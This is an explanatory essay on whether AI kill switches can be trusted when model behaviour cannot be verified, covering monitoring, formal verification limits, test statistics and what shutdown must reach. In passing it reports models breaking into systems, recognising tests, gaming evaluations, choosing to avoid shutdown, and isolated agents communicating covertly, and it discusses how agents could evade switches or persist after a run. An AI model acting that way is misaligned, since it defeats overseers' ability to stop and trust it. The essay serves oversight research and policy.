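# Whether a kill switch can be trusted when a system's behaviour cannot be fully verified

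## What a kill switch is and what trusting one means

A kill switch, or off switch, is any mechanism that lets people, or a device acting for them, stop a system from outside its normal operation. The idea comes from industry. A factory press has a button that cuts its power, and refineries and chemical plants have automatic versions, called safety instrumented systems, that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the term for mechanisms that rapidly interrupt an AI system's operation, or restrict what it can do, during a harmful incident.

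Politicians sometimes use "kill switch" to mean a legal power. The California governor's office uses the term for the authority to order a shutdown when a developer cannot or will not contain a dangerous system, according to Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Such an order still needs a mechanism to carry it out, and whether that mechanism can be trusted is an engineering question.

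The question became urgent in 2026, when advanced models carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its models had broken into another company's systems, and that two members of Congress introduced a bill to require shutdown capability two days later. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

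### The system that has to stop

A large AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called its model weights. A training process adjusts these numbers using large amounts of data, and no programmer writes them as rules. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Inference is the computation the trained model does to turn an input, such as a question, into an output.

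A model that only answers questions can do harm only through what people do with the answers. An agent is a model that takes actions through tools, often over many steps. It may search the web, write and execute code, or send messages. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes the difference as one of power to act, since an agent may augment or even replace a human actor. A run is one task that an agent carries out from start to finish.

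Many people use models that a company hosts. The model's weights are stored and run on servers in data centres, and the customer's computer only sends requests and receives results. The company therefore has physical control of the model. *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, as saying that a local cutoff is probably "technically trivial", because an operator can unplug a cable.

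The Indian Express (2026) points out, however, that AI systems run across data centres in many parts of the world, with backup systems meant to keep work going through an outage. A company that controls all the servers can still stop them all, provided that its command reaches every one and no backup system restarts the work elsewhere. If someone has copied the weights to a machine outside the company, the company's switch does not reach that copy.

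### Three links in a chain

Stopping a system takes three steps. First, a monitor, meaning a person or program that watches the system, notices trouble and raises an alarm. Next, a person decides to stop the system, or a rule fixed in advance triggers the stop. Finally, the mechanism acts. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, similarly divide the response to an AI that is no longer under human oversight into detection, escalation and containment.

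OpenAI's procedure has all three, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. An AI monitor reads the chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works toward an action, and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. The staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. They therefore stop the agent when in doubt, which is a sensible default. OpenAI also wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, which would remove the human decision.

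All three links have to hold, so their chances multiply:

**Chance of a successful stop = P(noticed in time) × P(decided in time, if noticed) × P(switch works, if used)**

P stands for probability. The words after the commas are conditions, so the second factor counts only the occasions on which somebody noticed, and the third only those on which somebody then used the switch. This makes the multiplication exact without assuming that the links fail independently. But an operator who estimates the third factor from calm drills will get it wrong if the agent interferes with the switch on the real occasions.

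Suppose the first two factors are 90% each and the third is 99%. Their product is about 80%. A perfect switch would raise it only to 81%, whereas improving monitoring from 90% to 99% would raise it to 88%. The product can never exceed the weakest factor, so the switch's reliability alone is a poor measure of safety. "A brake doesn't tell you when to press it," Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, said of a commercial product in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*.

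The middle link is easy to overlook because it involves no technology. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall that people would have to judge when a shutdown is warranted, possibly before they have all the information. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Vermeer thinks companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown disrupts their operations and helps their competitors. An operator who hesitates for these reasons lowers the second factor, as a broken cable lowers the third.

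A hypothetical company hosts an AI agent that does 1,000,000 runs a day. Almost all of them are harmless, but a run may turn dangerous, and the company must stop it within 60 minutes of the first visible sign of danger. About 700 runs begin every minute, far more than people could read, so a program has to do most of the monitoring. The 60 minutes must cover detection, decision and shutdown. If the monitor takes 20 minutes to raise the alarm and the staff take 30 to decide, the shutdown mechanism has 10 minutes to stop the run.

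Suppose that one run in a million turns dangerous. The company then needs its switch about once a day. Engineers call each such occasion a demand, and the chance that the switch fails when needed is the probability of failure on demand. The third factor in the formula is one minus this probability. With the earlier 80% chance of success, the company would fail to stop about 72 dangerous runs a year. A perfect switch would reduce that to about 69, and the better monitoring would reduce it to about 43.

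A kill switch works only if it leaves the system in a safe state, one in which stopping does no harm of its own. The international standard IEC 61511-1, which Schneider Electric quotes in a guide to safety terms, defines a safe state as the "state of the process when safety is achieved". The designer still has to work out which state that is. This is usually easy for a factory press, which is safe when it stands still. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer's records may leave some of them in neither the old place nor the new one, and other firms may depend on the stopped service for their daily work.

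### Two claims that are easy to confuse

A company that wants the public to accept its agent can claim that the agent behaves well, that its kill switch works whatever the agent does, or both. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a harmless agent may have a shutdown script that stopped working after a software update, which nobody has noticed because nobody has needed it, while a dangerous agent may have a circuit breaker that cuts its power every time.

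Every kill switch rests on the hope that people can know the second claim without knowing the first. This is reasonable because a switch can be much simpler than the system it stops. A relay that opens when a control signal disappears has two positions, and an engineer can examine both. Cutting the power to a server does not depend on what the server was computing. If the claim about the switch holds, and the other two links of the chain hold as well, not knowing how the agent will behave is easier to accept, because a dangerous run ends as an interruption of service.

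The hardest part to guarantee is "whatever the system does", because this includes anything the agent might do to defeat the switch, such as disabling it or moving its work somewhere the switch does not reach. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work. According to Axios, the company told customers that the kill order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". This is the second claim stated without qualification, and so far it is a company's description of its own product. Axios also reports that researchers do not yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them.

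Demonstrations often fail to distinguish the two claims. If an operator types an instruction to stop and the agent stops, its compliance on that occasion is evidence of good behaviour. It does not show what would have happened if the agent had ignored the instruction, which is the case people want a switch for.

Even a complete proof of the second claim would settle only the last step. An agent that hides what it is doing lowers the chance that anyone notices in time, however good the switch is. An assessment of the switch therefore cannot ignore the system's behaviour entirely.

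### What proof and testing can show

There are two ways to support either claim. One is verification, which means showing that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers, by proof or by an exhaustive check. Verification needs a specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. An engineer can work with a specification such as "The power is off within one second after the control signal ends", but "The agent does nothing harmful" is not yet a specification because nobody has said exactly which actions count as harmful.

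Testing means trying some cases and drawing a conclusion about the rest. One failure refutes the claim that a system never fails. A test record with no failures is harder to interpret. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the failure rate could still be. After n independent trials with no failure, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, 300 trials would all be clean at most about one time in twenty.

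Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. Their warning that an event absent from a series may still happen later also applies to machines. The true rate may be zero or just under the bound, and the clean trials alone do not show which.

The number of failures that a 1% bound allows depends on how often the switch or the agent is used. If the invented company needs the switch once a day, the bound allows up to three or four failures a year. The agent runs 1,000,000 times a day, so 300 clean test runs still allow up to 10,000 dangerous runs a day. If the agent did produce that many, and each needed a separate stop, a switch that failed 1% of the time would fail 100 times a day. The company therefore needs some evidence about the agent's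 behaviour even if it mainly trusts the switch.

The rule holds only if the trials are independent and have the same probability of failure each time, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* states. If a technician presses the same button 300 times in one afternoon, on one server with one version of the software, a fault in that software may cause all 300 trials to fail or none, so the technician learns little more than a handful of presses would have shown. A trial also counts as clean only if somebody would have seen a failure, which is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers of medical studies with zero recorded harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

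The trials must also resemble real use. In medicine this means testing a drug on the kind of patient who will take it. This is harder with AI. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* relays the International AI Safety Report's finding that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. For such a model, a thousand clean test runs may be poor evidence of how it will behave on its first run with a real customer. A stopping procedure that relies on the agent's cooperation is therefore only as predictable as the agent, whereas a circuit breaker opens the same way in a drill as in an emergency.

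## Why a large model cannot be verified completely

The invented company would have little need for a kill switch if it could prove that its agent never does anything dangerous, but nobody can prove that about a large model. The main obstacles for the company are the amount of work checking takes, the lack of an exact statement of what to check, and how little a clean test record proves. A theorem from the 1930s about what computers can decide sounds like the most final obstacle, but it has the least bearing on the company's case.

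### What the undecidability theorems rule out

Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no single procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run for ever. Computer scientists call this question the halting problem. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no program answers every instance of it correctly.

The proof starts by assuming that somebody has written a perfect halting checker. A second program can then be written that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text. The second program loops for ever if the checker's answer is "stops", and it stops if the answer is "runs for ever". When the second program is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever the checker answers, so the checker is wrong about it and cannot be perfect.

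In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it has that property. For example, no procedure can tell for every password checker whether it accepts exactly one password. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length, which anyone can check.

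Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply this reasoning to harm. They construct a program that runs an arbitrary program in isolation and harms people once it finishes, so the new program does harm only if the original one stops. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. They conclude that nobody can compute how to contain a superintelligence, by which they mean a machine far more capable than the best human minds. The paper appeared in a journal in 2021, and people often cite it as proof that advanced AI is uncontrollable.

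The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that must judge every possible program, and the company has only one agent to check. The theorem does not rule out proofs about a particular program, though such a proof may be hard to find.

The busy beaver puzzle illustrates both points. It asks which program of a given size, written for a simple abstract computer, runs longest before it stops, and no general method answers it for all sizes. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a program with five internal states that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Programs of this size can be written out in full on one line, yet when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved that about 40 of its rivals never stop. In 2024, 35 years after the program was found, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed a computer-checked proof that no other five-state program runs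 longer before stopping.

Limiting how long a program runs also helps, because whether it stops within a million steps can always be decided by running it for a million steps. A language model computes each piece of its output with a fixed number of arithmetic operations, and the company can cap the length of a run, so the number of cases is finite, however large. This argument is somewhat weaker for an agent that writes and executes its own code, because the company must also cap that code and make sure that none of it keeps running after the agent has finished. Aran Nayebi has similarly shown that corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction or shutdown, is undecidable in general but can be checked over a limited horizon.

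The argument also depends on a demanding definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues require a containment strategy to block a program when it would do harm and allow it otherwise. Rice's theorem does not rule out a more cautious checker that approves only the programs it can prove harmless and refuses the rest, including some harmless ones. A checker that refuses everything is a trivial example. A cautious checker's practical value depends on how many useful programs it can approve.

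Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers verify restricted kinds of program, such as those for scheduling trains. They argue that a superintelligence could not be restricted in this way, because it would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, since the seL4 operating-system kernel is written in C, which is as general as any language, and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Taking the world as input is a more serious problem, because there are too many cases to go through and harm depends on facts outside the program. Both are real obstacles to verifying a large model, though neither has much to do with undecidability.

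### The cost of checking every case

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible prompts of 20 tokens, which is about one sentence. A computer that had checked a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10³⁵ by now. Even a single prompt is hard to check completely, because a model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) note in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that each additional token multiplies the number of possible answers by the size of the vocabulary. An agent that reads web pages and files may process many thousands of tokens in a run.

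Verification tools reason about whole regions of inputs rather than checking inputs one at a time. A very small network can illustrate how. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

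Let the input x lie between −1 and 1. One neuron computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum. This sum is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. A tool that tracks only the range of each neuron calculates that both lie between 0 and 1, which gives a range of 0 to 2 for the output. It therefore cannot prove that the output stays below 1.5, although it does. The tool can prove this if it splits the problem at zero, because the first neuron is always 0 for negative x, the second is always 0 for positive x, and the output is at most 1 in both halves.

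A tool of this kind is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. Without splitting, it is incomplete, meaning that it fails to prove some true statements. Splitting makes it complete, but each neuron whose input can fall on either side of zero may double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Better mathematics is unlikely to remove this growth altogether. Guy Katz and colleagues, in *Reluplex* (2017), proved that checking such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method for solving NP-complete problems that avoids explosive growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Checking networks is this hard because a logic puzzle with yes-or-no variables can be turned into a network that can produce a certain output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A tool that could verify every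 network quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. The yearly competition for verification tools includes a set of networks built this way from random puzzles of up to 100 variables.

Typical cases can be easier than the worst case, and Katz and colleagues were able to verify properties of prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs about the aircraft's situation. The networks were about ten times as large as those that earlier methods could analyse. Some of the original checks took days, and a few never finished.

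*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how far the field has come since. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from the 16 reported a year earlier in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Tools now get about two minutes for each ACAS Xu question. The table gives a selection of the 2026 networks.

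| Network's task | Number of weights | What a successful proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | A box around the rewordings of one sentence, each given as 30 numbers |
| Advising aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ranges of the five flight measurements |
| Recognising images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of at most 1/255 to the pixels of one small picture |
| Generating road pictures | 500,000 to 68 million | Small ranges of five inputs that control the picture |
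| Recognising photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values of one photograph |

The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. This is impressive, but the percentage overstates how well the tools handle large networks. The sentence classifier, one of the smallest networks, accounts for 1,080 of the questions, while VGGNet16, a large one, accounts for 18. Contributors also choose networks and time limits with the tools' abilities in mind.

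Even networks trained to be easy to verify take a lot of computation to check. For one set of problems, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make verification easier, then ran the winning tool on 10,000 questions about each. Of the 60,000 questions, 2,994 were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each. The training also lowers accuracy. One of the better networks classified about 84% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and the tool could prove for only 66% that tiny changes to the picture would not change the answer.

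Large language models are much bigger than any of these networks. OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion weights in 2020, nearly 1,300 times as many as VGGNet16. The image-recognising transformers in the competition are a fairer comparison, because language models are transformers too. GPT-3 has over two million times as many weights as the larger of the two. In a transformer, the processing of each token draws on the other tokens through a mechanism called attention, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. The contributors made their transformers shallow and narrow, and replaced one of the standard components, because ordinary transformers are so difficult to verify.

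Some of the limits are engineering problems. Standard tools have to keep their largest tables of numbers in the memory of a single processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) spreads them over several processors with techniques that developers use to train large models. More memory will allow larger networks, but it does not reduce the number of cases to split.

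Size is only half of the problem, because even when a language model is small enough to analyse, the result may cover only one prompt. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million weights. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and they let those numbers vary slightly and calculated a bound on the effect. The variation was 3% to 7% of what it would take to turn a token into its nearest neighbour, so the original prompt was the only one in the region that a person could type. For the version with 355 million weights, the calculation took about 45 minutes per sample and certified 41% of the cases, while attempts to find counterexamples left open the possibility that up to 91% could be certified. Their figures for the whole network are not proofs in the strictest sense, because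 they depend on an error term that the researchers estimated by sampling and then enlarged as a precaution.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one small mechanism inside a model of GPT-2's size with a simple program and proves properties of it for a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. The paper states that this does not verify the unmodified GPT-2.

So verification has reached networks with over a hundred million weights, but only for inputs very close to a single chosen input. The company needs a result that covers every input its agent may receive. Faster tools will narrow the gap in network size long before they narrow this gap in coverage.

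### What a proof would have to state

Even with unlimited resources, the company would still have to tell the verifier what to prove. The questions in the competition give exact ranges for the numbers that go into a network and exact inequalities for the numbers that come out. A new version of the question format, released in 2026, can also relate several networks to one another and handle more complicated formulas. An engineer can use it to write that a collision-avoidance network must not advise a sharp turn when the other aircraft is far away. Nobody knows how to write "dangerous" in these terms when the output is open-ended text or a sequence of actions.

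Nazeri and colleagues define the specification as the set of all harmful answers. They say that listing these answers is not feasible, so they let an oracle decide which answers are harmful. The oracle may be a list of forbidden words, another AI model trained to recognise harm, or a human moderator. This makes the calculation possible, but the result now bounds how often the model writes something the oracle would flag, not how often it writes something harmful. If the oracle misses instructions for a weapon because they are in code, the guarantee does not cover them.

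They also assume that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever comes next. This lets a search stop at the first harmful phrase. The assumption is reasonable for a recipe for poison, but less so for a false claim that the next sentence refutes.

Actions are harder to specify than text. An agent's command to delete 10,000 customer records is the same text whether the customer or an attacker asked for it, so a specification that mentions only the command cannot separate the two cases. It also has to cover who owns the records and who authorised the change and, for other actions, what happens afterwards. An exact definition of harm therefore has to describe part of the world.

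The "guaranteed safe AI" programme starts from this point. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues ask for a mathematical model of how a system's actions affect the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be probabilistic. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a similar programme.

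The proposal avoids much of the previous difficulty because nobody has to prove anything about the large model itself. For example, the model could design a controller for a power grid and supply a proof that the controller keeps the voltage within limits. A small program would check the proof and, like the cautious checker described earlier, reject any design without a valid one. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so the search can be left to an untrusted model.

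Critics doubt that the model of the world can be good enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that a proof about symbols holds for the world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. For the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, he thinks nobody can write down the biology in enough detail or measure the starting conditions. Supporters can reply that engineers have always relied on imperfect models. A bridge designer, for example, does not know the exact strength of every beam and so allows a safety margin.

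That reply is convincing for power grids, aircraft and computer chips, where such models exist. The company's agent writes letters to customers, and no one has a model with known margins that predicts how a customer will respond to a letter. The programme therefore looks much more promising for well-understood technical tasks than for a general-purpose agent. Its supporters might accept this and conclude that people should use powerful AI for those technical tasks.

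Verifiers are improving, and AI is helping. The runner-up in the 2026 competition, a tool called vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions. According to Ladner and colleagues, its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, which supports the programme's hope that AI will make verification take less work. The organisers describe requiring tools to give checkable proofs of their positive results as a longer-term goal. At present people mostly have to trust the tool, and eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. There has been no comparable progress on the specification. The closest the competition comes to dangerous language is the sentence classifier, which has to recognise, for example, that a user is asking whether a chatbot is human.

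### Why clean tests promise little

Without a proof, the company has to test. By the rule of three, it needs about three million clean test runs to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a million is dangerous. That is three days of its normal traffic, which is expensive but conceivable. The result still allows up to about one dangerous run a day. To show that there will be less than one a year on average, the company needs about 1.1 billion clean runs, or three years of traffic. In general, to show that dangerous runs will average less than one in a given period, it must test three times as many runs as it handles in that period.

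Aircraft designers faced this problem decades ago. For functions on which a flight depends, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli pointed out that no test can confirm such a figure. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so even with 1,000 copies running side by side, the test would last about 114 years. They also considered having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. Voting helps only if the versions rarely fail together, and confirming that by testing takes as long as testing the whole system.

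The company has one advantage because it counts test runs instead of hours and can do many at once. But each run costs money, and a person or an automated system has to judge the result.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked a more practical question in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a system has worked without failure for some time, how long can one expect this to continue? Suppose that an observer begins with no opinion about the failure rate and treats all values as equally likely. After n clean runs, Bayes' rule gives roughly:

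**Chance that the next m runs are also clean = n / (n + m)**

After a number of runs without failure, the probability of at least one failure in the same number of further runs is one half. A year without failure therefore gives even odds of another such year. If a company has completed a million clean test runs and the system then performs a million runs a day in service, the probability of a dangerous run is 50% on the first day and about 91% within the first ten days.

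The formula depends on the starting assumption. An engineer with good reasons to expect a very low failure rate, for instance because the device is simple and its design is fully understood, may be much more confident after the same tests. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that very high confidence has to come mostly from such reasons, because no feasible number of tests can provide it. Engineers may have such reasons for a switch, but they mostly lack them for a large model because nobody can read its weights as a design.

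All of this assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which the International AI Safety Report gives reason to doubt. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that the ability to recognise tests has become more common and that models also exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. Joe Needham and colleagues measured the ability to recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. These figures are probably out of date, since newer models have replaced those of 2025, and the 2026 report gives no reason to think that the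 ability has declined.

A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it, but testers often cannot rule out a difference, and even a small one can make their statistics unreliable. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only 30 of 300 clean trials then count, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 10%. If the model recognises every test, the clean trials give no information about real use. A model may also have learned harmful behaviour that appears only under particular conditions, which testers will miss unless they happen to reproduce those conditions.

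*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from each test. It estimates how probable a harmful answer was, instead of only recording whether the model gave one. This is possible because a model assigns a probability to each token it might write. Two prompts may both have led to a refusal, even though one had a one-in-a-million chance of producing something harmful and the other had a one-in-a-hundred chance. Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities of a harmful answer.

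These highest probabilities grow regularly as the number of prompts increases. If p is the probability for the worst prompt, the logarithm of 1/p shrinks by about the same factor with every tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The logarithm has fallen from 6 to 4, two thirds of its earlier value. Two more tenfold increases take it to about 1.8, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should produce harm about once in 60 attempts. A tester who only counted harmful answers to the first 1,000 prompts would probably have seen none.

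Jones and colleagues fitted this relationship to the ten highest values in a small sample and tested it on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. They also forecast, with fairly small errors, how often models would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down in multiple-choice questions. When the forecasts of the worst prompt were wrong, they were more often too high than too low, which is the safer error.

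This is probably the most useful result on testing for the company, but Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. A sample of 1,000 runs would therefore cover only one day of service, and a year is 365 times longer. They think the method would extend further, and they may be right, but nobody has checked. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. This assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model's refusals or if the model behaves differently when tested.

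### What partial verification delivers

Verification is still useful, and it works best for small networks with clear tasks. The ACAS Xu proofs cover ranges of flight conditions, and the competition includes control systems with two to six measurements, where a proof covers every state within set limits. Such a proof is far more useful than a test because it leaves no gaps between cases. Failed proofs can also help developers repair a network. The winning tool found 1,182 counterexamples, which are specific inputs on which a network breaks its specification.

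Small classifiers can also guard large models by screening users' prompts before the model sees them. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) marks out regions in such a classifier's internal numbers that represent harmful prompts, and tests whether the classifier flags every point in them. A filter based on GPT-2 did not, although filters of this kind do well when people attack them with actual prompts. The failure is less alarming than it looks, because a point in such a region may not correspond to any text a person could write. With a weaker, probabilistic guarantee and a cautious setting of the filter, coverage was 98% for GPT-2 and 80% for the much larger Llama-3.1-8B.

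It is easier to prove that a large model is dangerous than that it is safe. Nazeri and colleagues treat all possible answers to one prompt as a tree that branches at every token. They steer a search towards branches that are likely to turn harmful and add up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Even if the search is badly steered, the true probability of a harmful answer cannot be lower than this sum, because further searching can only add to it. In their example, ordinary sampling at a low level of randomness found no harmful answers, so it could not rule out a probability of zero. A company could use such a result to justify withholding a model but not releasing it, since harmful answers may remain in branches that the search never visited.

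Verification is most useful for the ordinary software around the model. The program that decides which commands the agent may carry out, like a small kill switch, can be simple enough for engineers to prove properties of it. Suppose the company proves that its database refuses every deletion request from the agent's account. The proof does not depend on the model, so it remains valid for every prompt and every later version of the model. The agent may still cause other harm, such as sending a customer false information, but it cannot delete records through its own account, so the kill switch does not have to be fast enough to prevent that.

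## Deciding what has to stop, and how fast

The invented company cannot rule out every dangerous action in advance, so it still needs a way to stop a run. To judge whether its switch works, it first has to define "off". Otherwise, an engineer may see that the model has stopped producing text and record a successful test while a program the agent started an hour earlier keeps deleting files. A usable definition lists what has to stop, sets a deadline, and describes the safe state the system must be in afterward.

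### What "off" has to cover

A language model only produces text, and other software turns the text into action. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous systems, gives the example of an email. The model writes a request to send it, and an ordinary program with access to the email account carries out the request. Conventional measures can stop that program whatever the model writes. But the program can also keep running after the model has stopped, so the company operating the system has to consider several layers when deciding what to stop.

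The first is inference, which the company can stop quickly on its own servers, for one run or for all of them. The program may still carry out requests it has already received. If its developers gave it a second model as a backup, it may keep running with that one.

Blocking user access stops customers from starting new runs. It does little to stop a run in progress, because an agent can work for a long time without hearing from the customer. Blocking access is most useful when the customer is the source of the danger.

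The agent's credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let it use other services. Revoking them cuts the agent off from its tools even if the model and the program are still running. The program may then try another tool or another route, as Perez notes, so the company has to revoke every credential the run holds. But many services issue temporary keys, often valid for an hour, and accept them until they expire without checking whether the issuer has revoked them. One such key could keep working for the company's whole 60 minutes.

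An agent that can execute code can also schedule a job for midnight, rent a server or launch other agents, and these keep running when the original run ends. The company can stop only the programs it can find, so it needs a record of everything each run has started, stored where the agent cannot edit it. Agents can also leave messages for one another, which remain after the sender is stopped. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, communicated through a shared store of software components that they were meant only to read.

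Other firms may run copies of the model under licence. The developer can end a licence, but then depends on the licensee to switch the copy off. California's AI Transparency Act requires this if a licensee alters a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out, and the licensee must then stop using the system, though other licensees can continue.

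No switch can stop people from using published weights. The developer can close its download page, but anyone who already has a copy can keep using it. Unpublished models are also hard to recall. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete models it had built from its users' faces, and relied on the company's sworn statement that it had done so. Perez points out that people can copy weights quickly and that further training can make a copy hard to recognise.

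Some researchers propose processors that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews their authorisation. This could stop copies of a model held by strangers, provided they ran on such processors. Until such processors are in use, a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the kill switch for that model, so it has to be confident that the model is safe without one.

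### A payment that outlives the agent

Suppose one of the company's runs orders a bank at 10:00 to pay $40,000 to a fraudulent supplier, and this order is the first visible sign of danger. The monitor raises the alarm at 10:20, and the staff decide to act at 10:50. By 10:51, with nine minutes to spare, they have stopped inference, revoked the agent's credentials and ended every program the run had started.

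The bank accepted the order at 10:00, when the credentials were still valid. It makes the payment at 11:30 with that morning's other orders, because its procedure does not depend on whether the sender is still running. The switch worked if "off" means that the agent has stopped, but it failed if "off" means that the run does no further harm.

To prevent the payment, the staff have to take a new action, sending the bank a cancellation, and they need working credentials of their own to do it. If they block the company's whole bank account in a hurry, they may lock themselves out.

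With an instant payment, the money would be gone before anyone could react. Perez proposes that the law should require a delay between some instructions and their irreversible effects, so that a bank holds a transfer for a time or a deleted file remains recoverable. In this example, the bank would have to hold the payment for at least 60 minutes. If the first visible sign came half an hour after the order, the hold would have to last 90 minutes. Holds would also delay honest payments, so it makes sense to hold only large payments or those to new recipients.

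The same reasoning applies to the company's deadline. Sixty minutes is fast enough only if the agent cannot do anything both serious and irreversible in that time. If it can, the company needs to make the switch work faster or slow the agent down.

### When stopping does harm

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many of the city's driverless taxis stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo, which runs them, explained afterwards that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that the answers were delayed. Stopping is usually reasonable for a single uncertain car, but many cars stopping at the same junctions block traffic, so a designer has to work out the safe state for the whole fleet as well as for each car.

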